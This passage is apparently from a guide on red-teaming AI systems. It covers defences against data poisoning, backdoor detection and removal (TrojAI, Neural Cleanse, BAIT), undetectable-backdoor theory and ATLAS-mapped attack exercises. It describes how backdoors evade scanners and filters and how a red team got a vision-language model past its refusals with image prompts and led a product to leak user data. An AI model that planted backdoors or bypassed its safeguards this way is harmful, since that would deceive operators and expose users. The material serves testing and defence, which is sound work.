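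Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized them. Hashes also help only if someone checks them, and most of the download programs for two face datasets ignored the hashes provided. For the retest, the tester swaps a picture on her test server again and confirms that the supplier's own program rejects it. This check can't detect a photograph that was poisoned before its hash was calculated.

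The supplier can wait before using new material from sources that anyone can edit. Carlini and colleagues calculated that holding Wikipedia edits for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. In the retest, the tester adds marked records shortly before the cut-off, has a moderator remove them during the waiting period, and checks that they are missing from the finished dataset.

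Provenance records state where each photograph came from, who contributed it and when, and which models used it. They let the supplier limit how much one contributor can add and find the rest of an attacker's photographs after discovering one, but they don't block poison. The tester can give the supplier a single marked photograph, ask for all the others from the same account and every model trained on them, and compare the answer with her own list. She should also repeat this with photographs spread over 20 accounts, because an attacker can easily get round a limit per contributor by using more accounts.

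Filtering is the least reliable fix. Many filters judge whether text or code looks well made without checking that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues ran code from a deliberate data-poisoning service through a public set of filters. The filters passed 93.6% of the samples, close to the 95.0% for genuine code, even though 66.5% of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. A trivial change in punctuation raised the pass rate for the output of another kind of tool from 16.4% to 91.9%.

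Hu and colleagues add that their most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the trigger and the response as a fact. It contained no staged conversations for a filter to look for. A filter must also catch nearly every poisoned record when a few hundred are enough to plant the backdoor. One that catches 97% of 10,000 poisoned records lets 300 through, which is enough in the invented results above.

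Repeating the original poison would be a poor retest, because the supplier may have tuned the filter to that batch. The tester should make a new batch with full knowledge of the filter, as she would for an adaptive attack on a defence against adversarial examples. She should also measure how many genuine photographs the filter rejects, since rejecting unusual signs could make the model worse at reading them. She then trains the small copy on whatever gets through. If 40 poisoned photographs still pass but the backdoor needs more than 100, the fix has reduced the risk from this contributor, though a more persistent one could send three times as many and get enough through to plant the backdoor.

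## Checking a supplied model for a hidden backdoor

In the last of the supplier's four tests, the tester has to judge whether the supplier can trust the ready-made image model it bought as a starting point. The seller provided the model but not its training data.

Many organisations are in this position. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US government research programme that concentrated on finished models for this reason. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.

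### Why a good test score proves little

An accuracy test misses a backdoor if none of its photographs contains the trigger, which is why the poisoned BadNets model scored almost as well as a clean one. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because even a patch of four by four pixels, with eight possible colours for each pixel, has 8¹⁶ or about 280 trillion patterns, and the tester would also have to guess where to put it. A trigger can also be an ordinary object. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, which ran TrojAI, gives the example of a model that separates soldiers from civilians and classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Some triggers work only on one class or in one position, so a tester who stuck the right yellow square on a yield sign might see nothing unusual.

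### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester with the model file can calculate a likely trigger instead of guessing it. The best-known method is *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019). It relies on the fact that a small patch may be enough to make a backdoored model read every sign as a speed limit, while a clean model usually needs a large change to the picture.

For a suspected target class *t*, the method searches for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

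minimise over *m*, *p*:  Σ *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*), *t*) + λ‖*m*‖₁

The sum runs over a set of clean photographs *x*. The first term is small when the model assigns all the patched photographs to class *t*, and the second penalises a large patch. The program repeats the search for every class and looks for a class whose patch is abnormally small.

Suppose a model has seven classes and the searches give patches of 58, 62, 66, 68, 70, 74 and 12 pixels. The median is 66, and the median distance from it is 4. *Neural Cleanse* multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 5.9. The 12-pixel patch is 54 pixels from the median, which is 9.1 times 5.9. The method flags anything above 2, so it flags this patch. The tester can then put the patch on new photographs to see whether it works.

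The search is slow if the trigger affects only one class. For a model with 43 classes, a tester needs 43 searches to look for triggers that work on every sign, but 1,806 to try every pair of true and false classes. A TrojAI team cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods by concentrating on whichever patch was shrinking fastest. For object detectors, existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, although the programme allowed ten minutes. A new method took a few hundred seconds.

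Trigger reconstruction also depends on the trigger being small and consistent. TrojAI included triggers that changed the colour of the whole picture, like a photo filter, and a search for a small patch can miss these. Reese and colleagues also describe an attack, GRASP, that trains the model so that the gradient is of little use to the search near the trigger.

Clean models also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A white bar might make a clean model mistake a stop sign for a no-entry sign, because no-entry signs have a white bar. One TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, checks for this by finding the internal values that distinguish the two classes in clean photographs. If the reconstructed patch changes mostly the same values, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural weakness. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41%. A natural weakness isn't evidence that the seller planted anything,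 but the supplier may still want to repair it, since a vandal could exploit it too.

### Looking inside the model

Testers can also examine a network's activations, the values its internal units (neurons) take while it processes an input. Neurons that serve a backdoor often behave independently of those used for the model's normal task. A tester can run clean photographs through the model, find neurons that hardly respond, and investigate them. If she has examples with the trigger, she can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the activations it produces. In TrojAI's language models, probes often worked best in the early to middle layers, but their performance depended heavily on how the attacker had trained the model to produce the target behaviour.

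Activations can also reveal a trigger while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a language model, and rejects prompts that cause spikes in their activations. Its evaluation on 75 adapters measures the share of prompts containing a trigger that are rejected and the share of harmless prompts that are allowed through.

A tester can also examine the weights without running the model. She collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and summarises each layer's weights with figures such as the mean, the spread and the largest values. She then trains a classifier on these summaries and applies it to the suspect model.

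Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, which can spoil a comparison of their weights. One team sorted the weights by size before comparing them. On models trained from random starting weights to read German road signs, this raised the detection score from 0.44 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But on street-scene models that shared a pre-trained starting point, sorting lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.81, because the positions of the weights carried useful information.

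| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The model file and usually some clean inputs |
| Inspecting activations | The model file and clean inputs; for a probe, also examples with the trigger |
| Classifier on weights | The model file and a collection of similar models known to be clean or backdoored |
| Searching by queries | Only the model's inputs and outputs |

The supplier has the file and plenty of sign photographs, so it can try reconstruction straight away. To use a weight classifier, it would first have to obtain or train a collection of comparable models.

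### How the TrojAI detectors performed

TrojAI began in 2020 and ran as a series of rounds. In each round, the evaluators trained a set of models, roughly half of them with backdoors. They published some of the models, identifying which had backdoors, and withheld the rest. Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages. NIST ran these on the withheld models, using machines without network access, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand. Later rounds had fewer example models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored. The datasets contained 19,264 models in total, from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

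The main score was AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The table compares the best trigger-reconstruction result in several rounds with the result of one team's weight-statistics method.

| Round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | Not given |
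| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | Not given |

These are the best results, and scores varied widely between teams. In the February 2021 round, another reconstruction method scored only 0.61. The perfect score on language models is based on only 12 test models.

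When evaluators tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models, the detectors often did worse on models from other rounds. The best detectors from August 2020 did well on models from their own round, somewhat worse on December's and poorly on those from February 2021. By that last round, one team had detectors that also did well on the August models and reasonably well on December's, so experience with more kinds of model helped. In a separate experiment on networks that classify images of clothing, detectors scored up to 0.99 even when the triggers in training and testing differed, but those networks had only three to five layers.

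The evaluators also found that many detectors worked despite changes in model architecture and source data, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, training length, model accuracy and trigger characteristics. Adapting a detector to another field, such as from images to language, required substantial new work. A supplier choosing a scanner should therefore ask for results on models trained the way its own was, and on triggers that the scanner's makers had not seen.

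In their final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. Weight analysis is faster but works best on small models with good reference sets. They recommend that organisations combine several defences and set up an AI red team or a certification body to test models before critical use.

### Scanning open-weight language models

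The final report also says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This seems inconsistent with the perfect score in the table. BAIT, the scanner that achieved it, looks for the response the attacker wants rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer a secret phrase with "Michael! He is the best!" Once an answer begins with "Michael", the rest becomes unusually probable, even without the secret phrase. BAIT tries the words in the model's vocabulary as first words and flags the model if a continuation stays abnormally likely across many ordinary prompts.

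On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the baseline methods. It also worked through OpenAI's interface on three models whose weights are secret. But it relies on the backdoor producing a fixed sentence, and a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program the model writes produces no such sentence. The report's pessimistic conclusions mainly concern subtler attacks like this one, including attacks triggered by ideas instead of words.

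Other recent scanners examine the weights of open-weight models, which anyone can download. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) analyses how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. The original version of its test raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. With only six clean models, however, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

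*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its initial panel had three backdoored and five clean models, and its scanner labelled clean models "suspicious". During development, a harmless tutorial on a common text encoding set off an alarm because it resembled an attacker's payload. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for models in general.

A tester without the weights can still try to make a model reveal its trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's output back to it as the next input, and compared this loop with repeating one prompt. Across six language models, the loop found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% for the repeated prompt. On clean models, the loop raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 iterations, while the repeated prompt raised none in 1,200.

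A false-alarm rate of 0.17% sounds excellent, but it applies to one iteration and a scan needs many. If the iterations were independent and all models behaved alike, a scan of 100 iterations would find

1 − (1 − 0.0216)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 89%

of backdoors and raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean models. Real models differ. Both false alarms came from the same one, and the detection rate reached 7.0% per iteration on another. A buyer should still ask for the error rate of a complete scan.

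### What an alarm is worth

Even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate will mostly flag clean models if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
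| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 2%, are correct. In a TrojAI round, where half the models are backdoored, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. A buyer can't apply the 95% figure to models downloaded from the internet.

Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models, so 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. Under that assumption, an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to nearly 2%, which is a reason to investigate. A pass lowers the probability to about 1 in 9,500.

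Scanning the 5,085 flagged models again with a different scanner of the same quality would leave 81 backdoored and about 250 clean ones, if the two scanners made their errors independently. About a quarter of the models still flagged would be backdoored. The errors will probably overlap, because a natural weakness that causes a false alarm in one scanner may cause one in the other. A reconstructed trigger is more useful than a second score, since the tester can print it, put it on a sign and see what the model does.

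### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For every such test *D*, the difference

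|P(*D* flags a backdoored model) − P(*D* flags an honest model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the strength of the cryptography. The test therefore does hardly better than guessing.

One version of the result applies to testers who can only query the model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless a valid signature is hidden in the input's small details. A tester would have to forge a signature to find a triggering input, so the proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist. The method works on any classifier, but a tester with the model file might notice the signature check.

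A stronger version holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple training methods. In the main one, random Fourier features, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the layer after it. A dishonest trainer draws those weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

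If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a general scanner that could certify every possible model as free of backdoors. Some backdoors can still be detected, and TrojAI's detectors found many. The attacker in the proof controls the training process, including its random numbers, whereas a dataset contributor controls only some of the photographs. The stronger version of the theorem also doesn't cover the deep networks that engineers normally use to read signs. The theorem leaves open whether someone could remove a backdoor without finding it, and Reese and colleagues cite the paper as one reason TrojAI turned to removal.

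### Removing a backdoor or tracing the model

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on clean data, though part of the BadNets backdoor survived this. Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. A more drastic method trains the model on random labels until it can no longer perform its task and the backdoor no longer works, then retrains it on the task.

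TrojAI scored removal by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Fidelity is the fraction of the attack success rate (ASR) that backdoor removal eliminates, multiplied by the fraction of accuracy the model keeps. If removal cuts ASR from 90% to 9% and accuracy falls from 96% to 90%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.94 ≈ 0.84. For a clean model, only the accuracy fraction counts.

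In the 2024 image round, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. After pruning, the trigger still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on models that had never been backdoored fell to 51%, so a supplier that pruned every model as a precaution would ruin many good ones. The best method left the attack working 7% of the time and kept accuracy at 96% or more. But it uses 300 reference images to correct the model's activations as the model runs, and its makers had trained it on 288 models, half of them backdoored.

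Removal worked less well on language models. The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 also scored 0.52, and triggers still worked in about 66% of cases. Another entry reduced this to about 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-choice test, the score expected from guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. A retest has the same weakness as the original scan, because the tester can only try triggers she knows or can reconstruct.

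The alternative is to find out where the model came from. An attacker can download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. Comparing the file's hash with one the original publisher provides through a separate channel quickly exposes the altered copy and doesn't damage the model. The supplier can also compare the network's design with the published architecture, in case someone hid the backdoor in its structure instead of its weights.

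A hash can still match if an employee tampered with the model before release, or if the publisher unknowingly trained it on poisoned photographs. Multics customers, for example, received their trap door from the genuine manufacturer. The supplier should therefore also ask for records of the training data and of who could change the model.

Knowing a model's origin also helps the supplier interpret a scan. If the file came from an unknown account with a suspiciously familiar name, the supplier might put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10. An alarm from the scanner in the example would then be right two times out of three, often enough to justify discarding the file. For a model from a publisher with good records, the same alarm would more likely be false, and the supplier could have the tester investigate before paying for a replacement. If she confirms a backdoor, starting again from a model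 with a known history is safer than trying to repair this one.

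## Running a whole attack from first access to effect

Each of the supplier's four tests examines one part of its product: the model, the stickered sign, the training data or the bought-in model. A real attacker has to get through several stages in a row and may have to break into a computer along the way. In a whole-attack exercise, the red team starts with what an outsider would have and tries to cause the harm the supplier fears, which is a car reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

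### Why testing the model alone can mislead

Researchers often study models in isolation although companies run them inside larger pipelines, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. An attacker has to find the system, get access to it, avoid notice and turn a wrong answer into a real effect. The chance of the whole attack is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded:

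P(effect) = P(access) × P(unnoticed) × P(model fooled) × P(wrong answer causes the effect)

Suppose these chances are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. The attack fools the model 90% of the time, but the whole attack succeeds only about 7% of the time. A report that gave only the 90% would exaggerate the danger from a single attempt. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to

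1 − (1 − 0.0675)¹⁰ ≈ 50%

The supplier therefore also needs to know how many times an attacker could try before somebody stopped him.

Testing a model alone can also miss weaknesses elsewhere in the product. One ATLAS case study describes how researchers at the security company Skylight attacked Cylance's AI malware detector in 2019. They switched on detailed logging, which exposed how the product scored files, and discovered a second model that could override the main one. They then added features of harmless files to malware, and the second model let it through.

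Attackers can also exploit ordinary software flaws. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) examined 854 machine-learning code repositories and a database of known flaws. The most frequent problems included unchecked inputs and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, was among the projects with the most vulnerabilities. A malformed image file might crash such a library and disable a sign reader, with no need for an adversarial example. A roadside vandal couldn't deliver that file through the camera, but somebody with access to the car's network might.

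### Taking steps from both catalogues

Many ATLAS entries give the identifier of a matching ATT&CK technique, which helps a tester separate ordinary intrusion from work on the model.

| ATLAS technique | ATT&CK counterpart |
|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases, AML.T0000 | T1596 |
| Valid Accounts, AML.T0012 | T1078 |
| Acquire Infrastructure, AML.T0008 | T1583 |
| Create Proxy AI Model, AML.T0005 | None |
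| Craft Adversarial Data, AML.T0043 | None |
| Evade AI Model, AML.T0015 | None |

If a technique has a counterpart in ATT&CK, the tester can plan the step from that entry, and the defenders can look up how to detect it. According to MITRE, the April 2026 release of ATT&CK had 697 detection strategies for company networks. For a step without a counterpart, such as training a surrogate, the tester has to rely on ATLAS and the research literature.

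MITRE's links to ATT&CK are incomplete. Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) is conventional hacking, but MITRE refers readers to the whole ATT&CK Exfiltration tactic instead of linking to a specific technique. The tester has to choose the technique based on how she plans to copy the files out.

Microsoft's AI red team also maps its attacks to both catalogues where it can. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for each operation, the team records the system, the person it imitates, the tactics, techniques and procedures, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. The paper recommends starting from the impact and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, much as the supplier did with the harm it feared.

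### Microsoft's exercise on an Azure service

In ATLAS, MITRE marks each case study as an incident or an exercise. AML.CS0010 is a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's AI red team attacked an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform, to disrupt it.

| Step | What the team did | Tactic | Technique | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance | AML.T0000 | Conventional research |
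| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | Initial Access | AML.T0012 | Conventional hacking |
| 3 | Found the model file and its training data | Collection | AML.T0035 | Conventional hacking |
| 4 | Copied them out | Exfiltration | AML.T0025 | Conventional hacking |
| 5 | Used them to craft adversarial examples offline | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0043.000 | Machine learning |
| 6 | Reached the live model through an exposed interface for programs | AI Model Access | AML.T0040 | Conventional hacking |
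| 7 | Submitted the examples to check that they worked | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0042 | Machine learning |
| 8 | Replayed them and achieved its goal | Impact | AML.T0015 | Machine learning |

The team did no machine learning until the fifth step, by which time conventional hacking had given it white-box access. Ordinary file permissions would have been a defence against adversarial examples. If Microsoft had denied the account access to the model file, the team would have had to make a weaker black-box attack through the interface, where, as MITRE notes, the owner may be monitoring the queries.

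MITRE devotes one sentence to each step. It doesn't explain where the valid account came from, which matters because a team that gets an account from its employer skips what may be the hardest part of the attack. It also doesn't give a success rate or say whether Microsoft's defenders noticed. The exercise shows that the two kinds of work can be combined, but it gives little idea of how hard the attack would be for an outsider.

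In a second Microsoft exercise, in February 2020, the red team attacked without a break-in. Its target was a new product for running AI on local devices instead of in a data centre. The team found that the product's base model was public, downloaded it and studied its responses. It then built an automated system that kept altering an image, too slightly for a person to notice, until the model misclassified it. The sign-reader supplier has a similar exposure because it also built its product on a ready-made model. If outsiders can download that model, they can test attacks on something close to the product.

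### MITRE's printed patch against face identification

In case study AML.CS0012, also dated 2020, MITRE's own AI red team attacked a commercial face-identification service. It wanted the service to mistake one person for a particular other person. The team:

1. gathered information about the target model (AML.T0000);
2. got into the service with a valid account (AML.T0012);
3. connected to the model's interface (AML.T0040);
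4. queried the model to list the people it could identify (AML.T0013);
5. acquired similar face data from open sources (AML.T0002.000);
6. built a surrogate model from that data (AML.T0005);
7. calculated a visual pattern on the surrogate (AML.T0043.000);
8. printed the pattern as a patch (AML.T0008.003);
9. placed the patch where the camera would see it (AML.T0041);
10. caused the misidentification it wanted (AML.T0015).

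Using the account and connecting to the interface were conventional steps. Listing the identities, building the surrogate, calculating the pattern and fooling the model were machine learning steps. Printing and placing the patch required only a printer and access to the location, with no skill in either area.

The list of identities mattered because the service could return only those names. To make the patch work on camera, the team used expectation over transformation, which averages over viewing conditions in much the same way as the sticker calculation for road signs.

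MITRE files the seventh step under White-Box Optimization, which it defines as an attack by someone with full access to the target model. The team never stole the service's model and had full access only to its own surrogate, so Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) fits better. The attack depended on an account, public data and a surrogate that resembled the target closely enough, but a defender who went by the identifier alone might conclude that securing the model file would have stopped it.

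MITRE also gives no patch size, camera distance or number of attempts. The case study proves that such an attack is possible, but a customer of the service couldn't use it to estimate how often the attack would work.

### A planned exercise for the sign reader

The supplier's exercise can follow similar steps. The attacker is like the roadside vandal but has several weeks to prepare. He has no access to the supplier's network, and he wants the software to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

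If the budget allows, a different tester should carry out this exercise, because the first has already worked with the model file and would know which surrogate to build even without opening it again. The new tester gets only public material and a camera unit of the kind an attacker could buy second-hand. The identifiers in the table come from the July 2026 ATLAS file.

| Tactic | Technique and identifier | Tester's action | Evidence collected | Defender's chance to notice |
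|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Search Open Technical Databases, AML.T0000 | Reads the supplier's papers and technical blog to learn what kind of model it uses | Each document, its date and what she learned from it | Almost none |
| Discovery | Discover AI Model Ontology, AML.T0013 | Lists the signs the software can report, from a car's manual | The manual's version and the list | None |
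| Resource Development | Acquire Public AI Artifacts, AML.T0002 | Downloads a public sign dataset and ready-made models | File hashes, sources and download times | Download logs, if the supplier hosts the files |
| AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model, AML.T0005 | Trains three surrogates on her own computer | Training settings and accuracy on clean signs | None |
| AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data: Black-Box Transfer, AML.T0043.002 | Calculates sticker designs on the surrogates | Designs, software version and success on each surrogate | None |
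| Resource Development | Acquire Infrastructure: Physical Countermeasures, AML.T0008.003 | Prints and cuts the stickers | Cost, hours, materials and measured colours | Almost none |
| AI Attack Staging | Verify Attack, AML.T0042 | Shows the stickered sign to the camera unit, up to an agreed number of times | Every reading, including failures | Repeated odd readings, if the unit sends data to the supplier |
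| AI Model Access | Physical Environment Access, AML.T0041 | Puts the stickers on the supplier's sign at a closed track | Photographs, positions and the time it took | Track staff, in the place of passers-by or a road crew |
| Impact | Evade AI Model, AML.T0015 | Has a car approach the sign repeatedly, with a safety driver | Video, software logs and the result of each approach | A conflict with the map, or a reading that switches between two signs |

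The defenders have little chance to notice anything until the stickers are on the sign, so the supplier should use the exercise to test what happens after that. If the car's log shows that the camera detected a speed limit where the map has a stop sign, the exercise should measure whether that log reaches anyone and how long they take to ask about the sign.

To find out, the supplier shouldn't tell the staff who review these logs when the test will happen. A few managers have to know, so that someone can stop it. Afterwards, the tester and the defenders compare the times of her actions with the times of any alerts. An alert doesn't count if the analyst closed it as a camera fault.

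The stickers may well fail when the tester tries them on the camera unit, because attacks built on surrogate models often transfer badly. Ending the exercise there would leave the later steps untested, so she should record the failure and continue with a sticker design that the first tester calculated from the model file. The report has to state this switch clearly. If only the second design works, the exercise has shown that someone who had obtained the model could fool the car, but that the tester couldn't do so from public material.

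The supplier can use the tester's hours and expenses to judge which attackers could repeat the attack. An attack that took a specialist three weeks is beyond the vandal in the original threat model, who has one free evening. But if someone published a working design, the same vandal could print it without understanding how it worked.

The plan contains no break-in because neither attacker in the threat model enters the supplier's network. A carmaker worried about industrial spies could add one by following the Azure exercise. The tester would then use Valid Accounts (AML.T0012, or T1078 in ATT&CK), find the model with AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035), copy it out with Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025), and calculate the stickers with White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000). Defenders would have far more chances to notice this attack, since they might spot an unusual login, an engineer's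 account opening files it doesn't normally use, or a large outgoing transfer. The tester would also need new written permission, because the original agreement doesn't cover attacks on the network.

### Automating the repeatable steps

Testers of ordinary networks often automate exercises with Caldera, MITRE's free platform for adversary emulation. Its central server sends commands to small programs on the test machines. Each command corresponds to an ATT&CK technique, and the tester can chain several to imitate a particular attacker. The server records the results, so a company can rerun the same attack after a repair.

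Caldera gained AI attacks through Arsenal, a plugin that MITRE and Microsoft announced in 2023. Arsenal drew on Counterfit, a Microsoft tool that ran published attacks against machine-learning models from a command line. Microsoft's red team has since moved to PyRIT, an open-source framework for testing generative AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team uses PyRIT heavily because the growing number of products made fully manual testing impractical.

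PyRIT succeeded Counterfit at Microsoft, but it mainly targets systems that generate text and other content. Someone testing a sign reader is therefore more likely to use a research library such as Foolbox, CleverHans or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. MITRE lists all three as tools that attackers could repurpose.

In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter described guidance and playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems, which MITRE's Secure AI project had produced with its member companies. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against a company's chatbot, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text the chatbot reads. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions, so a tester can swap one language model for another and rerun the same attack. MITRE then planned to release the code publicly and add new Caldera plugins, and it expected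 the work to continue through 2026.

None of those first scenarios would help the sign-reader tester. She can automate training surrogates, calculating stickers and reading logs, but someone has to put the stickers on the sign. Choosing a surrogate from a few hints in a conference talk also takes judgement. Srivastava and colleagues favour a mixture of automation and human oversight because manual testing is inconsistent and can overlook ways in. Automated testing can also miss things, because a script repeats its author's omissions. Rerunning an old attack is useful for checking a repair but reveals little about how the system would withstand an attacker who changes methods.

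### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who uses the model's gradient to calculate the best change to an input. Security staff have long doubted that criminals do this. Anderson (2021), then at Microsoft, counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years in his talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*. Yet in a survey he cited, almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models.

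He and five other researchers then wrote the best-known statement of these doubts. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers beat AI systems with simple tactics, and that this is why companies haven't made defences against adversarial examples a priority. The researchers examined 100 web pages that might have been built to evade an AI detector of phishing, which is fraud through fake messages or websites. The attackers had used knowledge of the subject instead of optimisation, for example by cropping or masking parts of the page or stretching a company's logo.

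Bullwinkel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more than 80 operations covering over 100 Microsoft products. They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. One vision-language model usually refused written requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the team put the same kind of request in an image. In another operation, the team used hand-written prompts to discover a product's internal functions, got the product to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data. No single test of the model would have revealed that chain. But the paper doesn't compare success rates for the two kinds of technique, and the products tested were generative, so the findings may not carry over to an image classifier.

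Two incidents in ATLAS fit the argument. In China, two people bought face photographs and identity details on a black market, used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed these to a government tax office's face-recognition check through modified phones. They collected $77 million with fake invoices. In the United States, a man put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences that carried other people's details. He then wore the same wig in the selfie that the identity-checking company ID.me compared with each licence. Both photographs showed his own face, so they matched without any digital alteration. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million.

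MITRE's maturity labels support the same conclusion. Manual Modification, in which the attacker alters an input by hand through trial and error, is labelled "Realized", meaning a real attacker has used it. White-Box Optimization, Black-Box Optimization and Black-Box Transfer are labelled only "Demonstrated", meaning the evidence for them comes from exercises.

Some critics doubt that even the exercises reveal much about risk. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from ATLAS. It argues that some would not achieve what a real attacker wants, and that others come from academics with no malicious purpose, so it is unclear who else would attempt them. The second objection may apply to the face-identification exercise, because a thief with a valid account might find an easier way to profit from it than printing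 a patch.

Gradient attacks may also be missing from the records because defenders don't notice them. An attacker computes the gradient on his own machine, so the defender sees only the finished input. An analyst can recognise a stretched logo at a glance but may overlook a faint calculated pattern, or blame the error on a bad model. Published incidents therefore probably undercount these attacks by an unknown amount.

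The argument is also strongest for certain targets. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It explains that outsiders can't see inside a detector on a company's network or send it test queries, and that the detector's measurements depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely. A road-sign reader is more exposed on each of these points. Every car contains a copy of the model, and a car's owner can show it as many signs as he likes and choose the colour of one part of a sticker without affecting the rest.

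Physical attackers also have more reason to work out their design in advance. Someone sending phishing pages can easily try a thousand variations and keep those that get through. Someone who repeatedly sticks things on a road sign and waits for a particular model of car risks being seen, so it helps a lot to work out the design at home. A well-funded attacker can hire a specialist to do this once, then reuse the result against every car with the same software.

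A gradient-based test may reveal weaknesses that an attacker could find without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who uses fuzzing, which means trying large numbers of random changes and keeping the best. It assumes that this attacker would search in much the same way as its own gradient-based attack, but more blindly. If so, a tester using gradients can find in hours what a determined attacker might find in weeks. However, some weaknesses that gradients reveal may be too rare for random search to find.

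The evidence from cars partly supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view of what works in practice. The tape that fooled older Teslas needed no calculation, while published attacks mostly failed on recent production cars. But all the failed attacks were transfer attacks, so they don't show what an attacker with the car's own model could do.

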